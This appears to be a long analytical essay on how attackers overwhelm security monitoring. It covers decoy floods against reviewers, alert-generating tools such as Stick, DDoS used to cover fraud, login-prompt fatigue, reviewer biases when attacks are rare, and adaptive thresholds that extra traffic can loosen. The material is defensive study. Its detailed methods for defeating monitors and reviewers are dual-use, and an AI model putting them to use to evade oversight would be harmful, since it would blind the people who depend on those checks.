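In the model, real attacks and feints (the model's term for decoys) arrive one after another, and each raises an alert. The alert carries a label, such as the part of the system affected, but doesn't show whether the attack is real. An operator investigates and decides that the attack is real, that it is a feint, or that the evidence is insufficient. The operator is more likely to decide correctly with more uninterrupted time. Feints do damage because each new alert draws the operator away from the previous one.

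The proposed remedy, called attention management, highlights only one alert in every m. Software makes the others inconspicuous, for example by muting their sound, and records them as undecided. The operator can then work on a highlighted alert until the next highlighted one arrives.

In the numerical example, alerts arrive at random at an average rate b, and the operator needs an uninterrupted time T to investigate one. The operator has enough time if fewer than m alerts arrive during T, which has a probability of

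e^(−bT) × [1 + bT + (bT)²/2! + … + (bT)^(m−1)/(m−1)!].

Suppose that two alerts arrive, on average, in the time it takes to investigate one, so bT = 2. The formula then gives these results:

| Alerts highlighted | Share of highlighted alerts that the operator finishes | Share of all alerts that the operator finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Every one | 14% | 14% |
| Every second | 41% | 20% |
| Every third | 68% | 23% |
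| Every fourth | 86% | 21% |

An operator who ignores two of every three alerts finishes the most investigations. Ignoring more than that wastes time, because the operator often finishes one investigation before the next highlighted alert arrives and has to wait.

Huang and Zhu measure risk by adding a penalty for each undecided alert and subtracting a reward for each correct decision. When the penalty and reward are similar in size, risk falls and then rises as m increases, so some deliberate inattention is best. They call this the law of rational risk-reduction inattention. When the penalty is much larger than the reward, the operator does best to look at every alert, even if only briefly.

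The second result depends partly on how the model adds up penalties. It counts them per inspection, and a larger m means each inspection spans more alerts and so collects more penalties. If penalties are counted per alert instead, highlighting every third alert is still best in the example above, even if only undecided alerts matter. The benefit of ignoring alerts also depends on the interruptions. An operator who could let alerts wait and finish each investigation before starting the next would complete investigations of half the alerts, more than twice the best share in the table. Teams may therefore gain more from a queue that doesn't interrupt them than from hiding alerts.

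Nobody measured human performance in this work. The arrival rates, costs and accuracy levels are assumptions. One assumption is that an operator with enough time recognises every feint and 90% of real attacks.

A follow-up, *RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021), adds operator stress to the model, so operators become less efficient when too many alerts arrive during an investigation. Software learns from the operators' decisions how many of the next alerts to play down, from zero to three. In simulations of an industrial control system, the learned policy reduced risk by 16% to 20%, depending on the type of alert.

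The simulations also give the attacker a budget of $270 a day and set the cost of a real attack at four cents. That buys 6,750 real attacks, or 67,500 feints if a feint costs a tenth as much. At that price, a higher share of feints always increased the risk, and once feints exceeded 80% of the total, the learned policy was no better than leaving alerts alone. When a feint cost half as much as a real attack, a roughly even mix did the most damage. The prices are invented, but the pattern is that attention management stops working when feints are cheap and plentiful. In the flood against the invented monitor, feints make up 99% of hostile events.

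### The price of a decoy and the price of a review

Under random selection, an attacker needs K/r − A decoys to reduce the chance of review to r. For the invented monitor, that means about 1,300 decoys for a 50% chance, 10,900 for 10% and 119,000 for 1%. Each tenfold reduction in the chance of review takes roughly ten times as many decoys.

The operator can respond by hiring more analysts. Each extra daily review forces the attacker to send another 1/r decoys to keep the same chance, so when r is 10%, hiring favors the operator only if a review costs less than ten decoys. At the price Huang and Zhu assumed for a cheap feint, ten decoys cost four cents, and 11,000 cost $44. If a review takes 20 minutes, as Nahimana and Gaba assumed, an attacker who sends 11,000 decoys in a day raises the number of analysts needed to investigate every alarm that day from 61 to 672.

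A cheaper defense may be to make each attempt harder by requiring a payment, a delay or a computation on the sender's machine. If the invented service charged one cent per session, the 11,000 decoys would cost the attacker another $110, but honest users would pay $10,000 a day for their million sessions. Charging a dollar only for sessions that raise an alarm would cost the attacker $11,000 and honest users about $1,000. That ratio is better, but the honest users would be paying for the monitor's mistakes. The service could refund anyone whom a reviewer clears, but during a flood nine in ten alarms don't get a prompt review. An attacker who uses stolen cards or hijacked computers can also pass the burden on to the owners of those cards or computers.

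### Tools that set off alarms in bulk

In March 2001, the FBI warned about an unreleased program called Stick, as Tedesco and Aickelin recount in *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems*. Stick generated network traffic to match the published detection rules of Snort, an open-source intrusion detection system. In *Fun with Packets*, Stick's developer, Giovanni, described the target as the people behind intrusion detection. Organisations hire just enough of them to handle a normal load of alarms, so many false alarms make their staffing plans useless.

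In Giovanni's testing, Stick set off more than 450 alarms in two seconds. At that rate, 11,000 decoys would take about 49 seconds. The machine running the detector also reached full load and stopped responding to commands, so a flood can disable a monitor as well as its reviewers. Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001) tested the same weakness in Snort and argued that suppressing false alarms becomes orders of magnitude harder once attackers can produce them at will. Mutz, Vigna and Kemmerer (2003) named four tools of this type, which they called IDS stimulators.

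Snort's developers responded by making decoys harder to send. The early tools could set off an alarm with a single packet that had a forged return address and was made to look like part of an existing connection. From version 1.8, Snort tracked connections and ignored packets that didn't belong to one. To set off an alarm, the attacker now had to send at least three packets and find a machine on the monitored network that would answer. Tedesco and Aickelin point out that this can't protect every rule, because some real attacks consist of a single packet and some protocols don't use connections.

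Tedesco and Aickelin proposed limiting the flow of alerts with a token bucket. Tokens accumulate at a fixed rate up to a maximum, and each alert uses one up. Short bursts get through, but in a long flood the system holds back any alert without a token. If all alerts shared one bucket, decoys could use up the tokens and block the alert for the real attack. They therefore gave separate buckets to the steps of known attack sequences, and to each detection rule outside those sequences. The system also counts the alerts it holds back, so an analyst can see how often something happened.

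The test used traffic recorded at a hacking contest, where an attacker had repeated one kind of message about 7,300 times a second. Each bucket allowed two alerts a second and bursts of up to 20. The number of alerts fell from 300,741 to 696. However, the test measured only data volume and running time, so it doesn't show whether alerts about an attack hidden in the flood would have survived. A flood of one repeated message is also the easiest kind to throttle. The system had about 1,600 rules loaded, so if each had its own bucket, a flood that triggered all of them could still produce about 3,200 alerts a second, while the invented monitor's reviewers can handle only 1,200 a day.

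Throttling works better against ordinary noise. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of detection rule design at a security operations centre, found that rules caused significantly more work for analysts if they lacked throttling or didn't separate successful attacks from failed ones. The centre reduced its workload without losing coverage by improving its rules.

Grouping related alarms is similar to throttling, but it keeps a summary of what it removes. Reviewers then open one case instead of hundreds of alarms. But a real attack can end up in a group that looks harmless. Giovanni described how a search for machines with one particular back door could pass for a general scan if the attacker added other probes. Reviewers who trusted the "general scan" label would not look for the back door.

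Grouping alerts can also remove facts that investigators need later. The supercomputing centre's monitoring software combined many scanning alerts from one attacker into a single summary that didn't list the machines scanned. As a result, Yang and colleagues could identify the target in only 52% of 14.4 million alerts. They raised the number of known targets from about 18,000 to 69,000 by matching the alerts to separate connection records. The centre deletes those records after two years to save space, so this method works only for recent attacks.

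### Floods that cover fraud

Attackers can also overload a team without sending it any alarms to review. In 2012, several groups flooded US banks' websites with traffic. The OCC, which regulates national banks, warned in *Alert 2012-16* (2012) that the groups' aims ranged from publicity to diverting bank resources while they committed fraud or stole information online. According to the regulator, quoted in CU Times' *Threat of the Week DDoS May Camouflage Larceny* (2012), the flood could come just before, during or after the theft. Some floods also prevented customers from reporting suspected fraud and blocked the banks' messages to them.

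On Christmas Eve, three days after the regulator's alert, thieves began moving money out of the accounts of Ascent Builders, a California construction firm. Soon afterward, a large denial-of-service attack hit the firm's bank, Bank of the West. KrebsOnSecurity (2013) reported that the attack helped distract bank officials and that the thieves took more than $900,000.

In the queue model, such a flood reduces K but does not change the number of alarms. If an emergency took away nine in ten of the invented monitor's reviewers, the rest could open only 11% of a normal day's alarms, about the same share as during the decoy flood. Checking for sudden increases in alarms would not reveal the problem. Banks can protect against such a flood by keeping fraud staff out of the response to website outages, though the outages may then last longer.

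Some fraudsters use the same idea against individuals, burying a bank's or shop's notice of a fraudulent purchase under thousands of unwanted emails. The victim is the only reviewer and has time to read perhaps a few dozen messages. A spam filter can remove many of these emails, but one strict enough to remove all of them may also remove the notice.

Attackers can also wear down a single reviewer with repeated login prompts. In September 2022, Uber reported that an attacker had kept trying to log in to a contractor's account, probably with a purchased password. Each attempt sent the contractor an approval request. The contractor rejected the early requests but eventually accepted one. The attacker hid none of these requests and needed only one to be approved. If someone wrongly approves 2% of requests, the chance of at least one approval in 50 requests is 64%, even if fatigue doesn't raise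 the error rate.

Limiting the number of login requests per account would reduce the chance that a user approves an attacker's request, but anyone with the password could then lock out the real user by using up the limit. Services can instead ask users to approve a login by typing in a number shown on the login screen. People who haven't tried to log in don't have the number, so they can't approve a request just to stop the prompts, although an attacker can still phone them and read it out.

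### High volume without a deliberate flood

Most overload can be explained without assuming that anyone caused it deliberately. Yang and colleagues obtained 115.6 million network alerts covering four years at the supercomputing centre, and sorted those from December 2020 to July 2022 by cause.

| Cause | Meaning | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| True attacks | Attackers got in or caused damage | 1,114 | 0.01% |
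| Attack attempts | Attackers tried and failed | 3.9 million | 27% |
| Benign triggers | The rule matched correctly, but the activity had a legitimate explanation | 7.1 million | 49% |
| Unknown | The researchers could not determine the cause | 3.4 million | 24% |

Most of the attempts were automated network scans, which attackers send to huge numbers of organisations to find an easy way in. Such scans can fill a queue even if nobody intends to distract its reviewers. Two harmless causes produced more than a third of all alerts. Outside security firms working with the centre set off 2.7 million by testing its defences, and faults in the monitoring system's logging caused another 2.6 million.

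The study can't rule out that some of the unknown alerts were deliberate decoys. The data cover only network alerts at one centre, which keeps parts of its network open to researchers elsewhere. Companies with closed networks may see a different mix of alerts.

Real attacks also produce many alerts. In November 2021, an attacker got into one of the centre's servers through a database account without a password. The break-in raised no alert, but the attacker then used the server to scan other machines and guess passwords, which raised 1,101 alerts in about three and a half hours before an analyst cut the server off. Machines there raised an average of 0.14 alerts every four hours. A rule that discarded repeated alerts without counting them would have removed one of the clearest signs of the break-in.

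The centre's three true attacks in this period each involved an unusually rare combination of alerts on one machine. Yang and colleagues suggest giving such combinations priority, which would help against floods of common scans. But three cases are very few, and a tool like Stick, which can trigger a whole set of rules in random order, would make rare combinations common.

The centre automatically blocked the sources of 45% of the alerts. That still left about 13,800 alerts a day for a team of nine, or more than 1,500 each. Automatic blocking also affects legitimate activity. About 39% of the alerts it handled were triggered by benign activity, such as scans by security firms. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the blocking system. Blocking is riskier still when attackers can forge their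 addresses, because they can then choose who gets blocked. Giovanni said automated responses were rare in 2001 because of this danger of self-inflicted denial of service.

Maintainers of open-source software have more recently had to deal with many vulnerability reports written with AI. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data transfer program curl, wrote in January 2026 that fewer than 5% of reports were turning out to be real, down from more than 15% in earlier years. Most senders seem to have wanted a reward, not to hide an attack, but each report still took up volunteers' time. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of that month. Ending rewards discourages worthless reports without charging anyone a fee, but researchers who find real flaws also lose their pay.

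Security companies increasingly offer AI to investigate alarms. In SecurityWeek's *Alert Fatigue Is Becoming a Security Threat of Its Own*, Merlin Gillespie of the security firm Cybanetix estimates that machine learning and language models can do 90% of the work of sorting and investigating alerts. Several of the executives interviewed sell such products. Gillespie also describes an experiment in which an AI agent misread a threat and invented a sequence of attack steps.

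Suppose that triage software correctly closed 90% of the hypothetical monitor's false alarms and decoys, and wrongly closed 10% of its true alarms. During the flood of 11,000 decoys, about 1,280 alarms would remain, and reviewers could open 94% of them. The real attack's chance of reaching a reviewer would rise from 9% to 76%. But on a normal day, the software would lower that chance from 90% to 81%, because reviewers could open every alarm without it. An operator could avoid this loss by switching the software on only when there are more alarms than reviewers can open.

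An attacker could then send ten times as many decoys and bring the chance back down to about 9%. With better decoys, the attacker might need far fewer. If the software relies on the same evidence as the monitor, an event that fools one may well fool the other, and the 90% figure would no longer hold. Tests on ordinary false alarms can't show how well the software would handle decoys designed to get past it.

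## Human reviewers when attacks are rare or false alarms common

The calculations so far assume that reviewers recognise every attack they open. Real reviewers miss some, and how many they miss depends partly on what they have seen before. People looking for something rare often overlook it when it appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. People who receive mostly false alarms may start to ignore alarms or answer them late, which is called the cry-wolf effect or, usually in hospitals and security teams, alert fatigue. A reviewer affected by low prevalence examines an attack and decides it is harmless, while one who has lost trust in the alarms may not examine it at all.

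Reviewers see only the sessions that raised an alarm, so the share of real attacks among the sessions they review equals the monitor's precision. For the invented monitor, that share is 8.3% on a normal day, 0.75% during the flood of 11,000 decoys, and 0.009% when attackers strike once in ten days. Attackers can make real attacks rare in the queue by attacking less often or by adding decoys. If the monitor's 61 analysts share the alarms equally, each sees about three real attacks every two days in normal times, but about one every two years when attackers strike once in ten days.

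### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which also produced the ROC curve, describes a reviewer with two numbers. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the reviewer can tell attacks from benign sessions. The criterion, c, is how much evidence the reviewer demands before calling a session an attack. If D is the reviewer's own detection rate and F the reviewer's own false-positive rate, then

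d′ = z(D) − z(F)

c = −[z(D) + z(F)] / 2.

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A reviewer who catches 84% of attacks and wrongly flags 16% of benign sessions has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. A reviewer who catches only 50% and wrongly flags 2.3% also has a d′ of 2, but a c of 1, which means a stricter criterion.

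A loss of sensitivity moves a reviewer to a worse ROC curve, while a change in criterion moves the reviewer along the same curve. An operator can therefore try to undo a shift in criterion without making anyone better at recognising attacks.

### Missing targets because they are rare

In the best-known demonstration, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to find targets in artificial baggage images. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, summarise this result and list later ones for road hazards, skin lesions and mammograms. They also describe a common explanation, which is that people who rarely find anything give up each search sooner and require more evidence before they report a target.

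*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, July 2026) is the largest synthesis of these experiments. It combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a search in which 40% to 60% of displays contained a target and one in which 1% to 30% did. It reports the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. For the criterion, g was −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). The minus sign means that people were stricter when targets were rare, and the shift is very large by the standards of psychology. Sensitivity showed no reliable change, with a g of 0.13 (interval −0.11 to 0.37).

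The criterion shifted by about 0.97 more when people learned after every display whether they had been right. It also shifted more when the gap in prevalence between the two conditions was larger. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners.

The figure of −1.80 is probably too large, because smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, which can happen when journals favour striking results. The synthesis also left out more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons because they lacked usable data. Most of the low-prevalence conditions used rates between 2% and 5%, and few used rates below 1%. The invented monitor's normal queue is within the tested range, but when attackers hold back, only about one in 11,000 alarms in its queue is an attack.

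Data on such rare targets come mainly from a baggage-screening game. Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of its players' searches in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rare items were not the same objects as the common ones, so some of the gap may reflect how hard each was to see.

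Professionals at work miss rare targets too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The extra cases raised the share of patients with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing them. Nine months after this phase, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half of the cases had cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, while the six missed 12% in the laboratory. Every laboratory reader found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

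The false-positive rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. With these rates, the formulas give a criterion that was stricter by 0.44 in the clinic and a sensitivity of about 1.4 there, compared with 1.8 in the laboratory. So readers in this study may also have been worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue in the clinic. But the settings differed in more than prevalence, since the laboratory readers knew they were in an experiment and that no patient depended on their answers.

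Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people who rarely see a target get used to answering "no" quickly, and that many of their misses disappear if they can correct their last answer. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, point out that this works for simple searches, but that in harder ones the option to correct did not remove the effect of rare targets. An undo button is easy for an operator to add, but reviewing alarms is usually closer to a hard search.

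### Low prevalence as an attack

In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) tested the effect with email. Participants did simulated office work with 300 messages, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were cyberattacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, and accuracy fell logarithmically as attacks became rarer. A better automatic filter makes the remaining attacks rarer, so people become more likely to miss each one that gets through. Sawyer and Hancock call this the prevalence paradox. They also suggest that someone could deliberately make attacks rare and target the person instead of the filter.

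The experiment supports the first half of that idea better than the second. It set the attack rate for each group in advance, so it did not test an attacker who holds back for weeks and then strikes. At the 1% attack rate, each participant received only three attacks, so the result depends on averages over many people.

An attacker who holds back also gets fewer attacks past the reviewer. At the miss rates in Wolfe's experiment, a reviewer would miss 35 attacks if 500 of 1,000 events were attacks, and three if only ten were, even though each attempt is about four times as likely to succeed in the second case. Holding back suits an attacker who needs one valuable success and has few chances to try, such as someone planning a single large theft, but it makes little sense for a spammer.

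### When a stricter criterion is the right response

Calling this an error may seem wrong, because under the expected-cost rule a reviewer should demand more evidence when attacks are rarer. Evans and colleagues agree that caution about rare events is usually wise.

Suppose the invented monitor's reviewers have a sensitivity (d′) of 2, their evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, and missing an attack costs the operator 20 times as much as blocking a legitimate customer. On a normal day, with 11 false alarms for every real alarm, the criterion with the lowest expected cost catches 90% of the attacks in the queue and blocks 24% of the benign sessions. With 11,000 false alarms for every real one, the lowest-cost criterion catches only 1.5% of the attacks and blocks almost no customers. Reviewers who minimized the operator's costs would therefore let nearly every attack through.

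The conclusion changes if misses do more harm. If one missed attack did as much damage as blocking 20,000 customers, the normal day's criterion would remain the right one even with 11,000 false alarms for every true alarm. Cancer screening, airport security and monitors that look for a few catastrophic events are plausibly closer to this case.

The argument fails if attackers are holding back on purpose, as does the case for ignoring every alarm when attacks are rare. If attacks on the invented monitor returned to 100 a day while reviewers still used the strict criterion, they would recognise one or two of the 90 attacks in their queue instead of 81. Real people shift their criterion much less than this ideal reviewer does. Wolfe's volunteers still found 70% of targets at a prevalence of 1%. Because real reviewers adjust less, they would catch more of the attacks when the rate rose again.

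How long the weakness would last depends on how fast reviewers learn. Tai, Grange and Honey (2026), in *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, cite evidence that people can form an expectation about prevalence after as few as ten targets, though other recent work suggests that adapting to a change takes longer. After attacks resumed, an analyst on the invented monitor's team would take about a week to receive ten of them. Learning would take longer if the analyst mistook some attacks for benign sessions, because those would give no sign that attacks had returned.

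Tai and colleagues found that accurate warnings about how common hazards would be did not cancel what people had learned from experience. In their experiment, 48 students played firefighters who had to remove explosive cylinders from a virtual burning building and leave similar, harmless ones alone. The students trained with an average of either two or six explosive cylinders per round and were then told, truthfully, whether the number would rise, fall or stay similar. Students who saw fewer explosive cylinders than in training removed more harmless ones than students for whom the number stayed similar. Students in every group missed few explosive cylinders, so the experiment doesn't show that people used to rare hazards would ignore a warning that more were coming.

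### When rarity widens the idea of a threat

When something becomes rare, people can also start to define it more broadly. In seven studies, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, asked people to sort items one at a time and then made one kind of item rarer. In the first study, students judged whether each of 1,000 dots, ranging from purple to blue, was blue. As blue dots became rare, the students began to call purple dots blue. In later studies, people who saw fewer threatening faces began to judge neutral ones as threatening, and people who saw fewer unethical research proposals began to reject ambiguous ones. The shift still occurred when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, and when they paid people to stay consistent.

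Feedback explains much of the contradiction. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) repeated the dot task with 51 usable participants and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. Participants became stricter about calling dots blue when they were told after each dot whether they had been right, and looser when they were not told. Sensitivity stayed about the same in both cases.

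Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice only how often they answer "blue", and may correct for an unusually long run of "not blue". People with feedback, they suggest, see that most of their mistakes are now false positives and try to make fewer of them. In a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who had already done the task with feedback did not adopt the looser criterion. Caruso and colleagues report that withholding feedback in search tasks has removed the shift towards strictness but has not reliably produced a shift the other way.

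Security reviewers usually get lopsided feedback. They find out fairly soon if an alarm they escalated was false, but if they close a real one, they may not hear about it until the damage comes to light months later, if ever. Since the mistakes they hear about are mostly false positives, they will probably start to require more evidence before escalating, which favours an attacker who holds back. Teams that never learn whether their decisions were right could instead report more and more harmless behaviour. In that case, the attacker's absence would create extra work for the operator and lead to some customers being wrongly blocked, but it would not make the next attack easier to miss.

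### Neglecting alarms because most are false

Later studies support part of Axelsson's prediction that a security officer would learn to ignore an unreliable detector.

In the laboratory, people often answer alarms in proportion to how many are real. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, gave students a main task and interrupted it with alarms that were real 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten students roughly matched their response rate to that percentage, and most of the rest answered either nearly all alarms or nearly none. Matching is a poor strategy if people can't tell which alarms are real, because someone who answers a random quarter of the alarms answers only a quarter of the real ones. If reviewers matched the invented monitor's precision of 8.3%, an attack would have a 7.5% chance of being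 flagged and examined, even with enough reviewers to examine every flag, though the experiment didn't test alarms that unreliable.

Hospitals provide the most field data. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours, during which patient monitors raised 5,070 alarms. Of the alarms about patients' condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward required no action. Nurses took longer to respond if they had received more of these unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours. That fits the cry-wolf effect, but nurses may also be busier when there are many alarms.

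Ancker and colleagues (2017) examined how 112 primary-care clinicians responded to electronic reminders and drug warnings. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit, and 10% less likely with each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. Response rates to newly introduced alerts did not decline over time. This suggests that clinicians reacted to the number and repetition of reminders, and offers little support for the idea that people wear out after months of alerts.

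Air traffic control is an important exception. Wickens and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, studied 495 collision warnings from five US control centres, nearly half of them false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings left more warnings unanswered, but the study found no evidence that they ignored more of the real ones or answered them later. Many had already changed an aircraft's course before the warning appeared. Controllers can judge a warning independently because they watch the aircraft on radar. The invented monitor's reviewers can't watch a million sessions this way, so they depend much more on the alarms to know where to look.

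Evidence from security teams is thinner. For *99% False Positives* (USENIX Security 2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centres and interviewed 21. Participants said a very high share of alarms were false, and they blamed most of the false alarms on legitimate activity that correctly matched a rule. Yang and colleagues later found the same cause behind half of the alerts at the supercomputing centre. Interviews can show what analysts find burdensome, but they can't measure how many attacks analysts miss because of false alarms.

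In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate on Analyst Performance*, Layman and Roden (2023) had participants sort simulated intrusion alarms into real and false. The alarms were 50% false for one group and 86% false for the other. The second group's median precision was 47% lower, and its participants took 40% longer. The groups did not differ significantly in the share of real alarms they recognised.

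Bayes' rule predicts a similar fall in precision even if participants' judgement stays the same. A participant who recognises 80% of real alarms and wrongly accepts 20% of false ones would have a precision of 80% in the first group and 39% in the second. The extra time also suggests that participants were not neglecting the task, since people who had stopped caring would presumably have hurried.

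These results suggest that Axelsson's prediction is too strong. Reviewers seem most likely to neglect alarms that interrupt other work, as they did for the students and the nurses, and less likely to when judging alarms is their whole job. But short experiments can't rule out that analysts lose interest over months, and no study here tested a precision as low as the invented monitor's.

An attacker trying to destroy reviewers' trust would gain little by spreading a few decoys across all the invented monitor's alarms. Adding 110 decoys a day, which reviewers have time for, lowers precision only from 8.3% to 7.5%. Fewer decoys could do more damage if they all triggered one kind of alarm that reviewers still trust. If one rule normally raises five alarms a day and three are real, adding 50 decoys a day lowers its precision from 60% to about 5%. The overall figures would hardly change, so the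 operator would notice only by tracking precision for each rule.

### Planted tests

Researchers have tried many ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect, most of them without success. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists failed attempts such as forcing people to wait before answering, splitting a display into two parts and showing people which areas they had not yet looked at. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) reports that only one of the seven approaches Wolfe and colleagues tested in 2007 raised detection. That approach inserted short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also raised false positives.

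Airports already use a similar system called threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who reports it learns at once that it was a test. Becker and colleagues explain that many countries require the system, mainly to train screeners and check their performance, and that screeners who fall below a set standard must take more training. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) cites one study of working screeners in which the system inserted threats at a rate of 4%, which is low but well above the rate of real ones. Becker and colleagues cite research that found better detection at airports with the system than at those without it. Governments keep performance data secret, so outsiders can't tell which settings work best.

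Becker and colleagues directly tested whether planted targets improve detection. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays that always contained a T, each followed by feedback, raised detection of the other Ts. False positives stayed below 2.2%.

The second experiment tested how similar the planted targets must be to the real ones. The 160 participants looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how many of the planted targets were of each kind. Detection improved most for a letter that made up all of the planted targets and did not improve for a letter that was never planted. In a third experiment, eye tracking showed that participants looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often, which may explain this result. In a fourth, planted targets helped people find the letter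 that made up 80% of them even without feedback, but helped them find the other letter only with feedback. Chen and Howe describe an earlier result that fits this pattern, in which showing people a water bottle in 44% of bags did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%.

Chen and Howe's own experiments are less encouraging. They compared planted targets with double reading, in which two people examine each image and a third settles disagreements. With planted targets, only one person examined each image at first, and the initial readers spent the time saved on extra images that all contained a target. This kept their workload the same but raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the experiment with tumour-like shapes, planted targets raised detection but almost tripled the false-positive rate, to about 20%. Sensitivity was about the same under both methods, so Chen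 and Howe recommended against a clinical trial.

The two sets of results are compatible. Becker's letters were so easy to tell apart that people hardly ever reported a target that wasn't there, whereas Chen and Howe's targets were easy to confuse with the background. Alarms are more like Chen and Howe's targets, because the monitor has already removed most sessions that look clearly harmless. An operator who plants tests should therefore expect reviewers to catch more attacks and to block more legitimate users. That trade is worthwhile if missed attacks do enough harm, but false feedback could produce a similar shift. Kunar and colleagues told untrained volunteers that they were missing about 40% of cancers, against an invented average of 20%. The volunteers then missed fewer cancers and reported more that weren't there, again without a significant change in sensitivity. Lying to professional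 reviewers about their results would be hard to defend or to keep up, whereas planted tests let the operator give them accurate results.

Planted tests also help against attackers who hold back, because the operator decides how often the tests appear. If attacks on the invented monitor almost stopped, 90 tests a day would replace the missing real alarms and keep the rate reviewers see at 8.3%. Assuming 20 minutes per alarm, as before, reviewing the tests would take 30 hours a day, or five analysts. They would fit within spare capacity on quiet days, but during a flood each test would take a review away from another alarm.

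The tests would also measure how many attacks reviewers miss. With one real alarm every eleven days, an operator would need years to notice that detection had fallen from 90% to 70%. With 90 tests a day, the operator would notice within days. Evans and colleagues suggested a similar audit for breast screening. But such an audit covers only the kinds of attack the operator thought to plant. If Becker's results carry over, reviewers would get better at finding those kinds, and their test scores could rise while an unfamiliar attack remained as easy to miss as before.

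## Thresholds that adjust themselves to recent traffic

Many alarm thresholds adjust to recent traffic, much as reviewers adjust to what they have recently seen. Fixed thresholds go out of date as customers change their habits and traffic grows, and a large system has too many thresholds to reset by hand. In *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors*, Bridges, Jamieson and Reed ran 2,492 detectors on a simulated network, two for each internal address. Each detector updated its model of normal activity after every event. They warn that on such a system a slightly wrong threshold can produce tens of thousands of alerts an hour.

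A threshold that depends on recent traffic also gives attackers some influence over it, because they supply part of that traffic.

### Dividing an alarm allowance by the data rate

Bridges and colleagues start from p-values. An event's p-value is the probability, according to the detector's model of normal activity, of seeing an event at least as unusual. If the model is right, no more than a share β of events will have p-values of β or below. An operator who can handle r alarms a minute and receives v events a minute therefore raises an alarm on every p-value up to

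β = r / v.

The operator doesn't need to know the base rate or the distribution of the data. The limit on alerts holds only on average, so a burst of very unusual events can still exceed it. The limit also depends on how well the detector's model fits the traffic. On data from a real office network, a detector with a badly fitting model produced more than 60 alerts at a threshold that should have produced two.

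The paper also points out that an attacker who knows the rule and can raise v at the time of the attack can push β towards zero and hide events that would otherwise have raised alarms. The extra traffic should look ordinary, unlike decoys, which have to look suspicious.

Suppose the invented monitor uses this rule with an allowance of 1,000 alarms a day, which gives its usual false-positive rate of 0.1%, and that its scores follow two bell curves of equal width. Its detection and false-positive rates then imply that attacks score 4.4 standard deviations above benign sessions on average. If an attacker adds nine million ordinary sessions, β falls to 0.01% and the detection rate falls from 90% to 74%. The monitor still raises about 1,000 false alarms, so the day's total only drops from 1,090 to 1,074. With 99 million extra sessions, it would still detect 54% of attacks. Hiding a typical attack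 therefore takes a lot of extra traffic, but hiding one that barely raises an alarm takes much less. For example, an attack with a p-value of 0.06% no longer raises an alarm once traffic doubles, because β falls to 0.05%.

One of the paper's tests shows a similar effect by accident. The researchers merged a recording of an attack with a recording of ordinary traffic, which nearly doubled the data rate during the attack. They allowed one alert a minute and recalculated β each minute from the previous minute's traffic. The adaptive threshold flagged 0.21% of the attack events with a precision of 32%, compared with 0.40% and 86% for a fixed threshold based on the same allowance. The researchers call the lower precision an artifact of the simulation. That is fair when judging the method on ordinary traffic, but an attacker could create the same conditions on purpose. The adaptive threshold still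 raised nearly 50 alerts at the start of this attack, because the attack began with a conspicuous scan.

Bridges and colleagues propose fixing this with a separate detector for the data rate. It makes one decision per fixed interval, so extra traffic can't make the detector's threshold stricter. They say this easily solves the problem, but neither of their experiments includes it.

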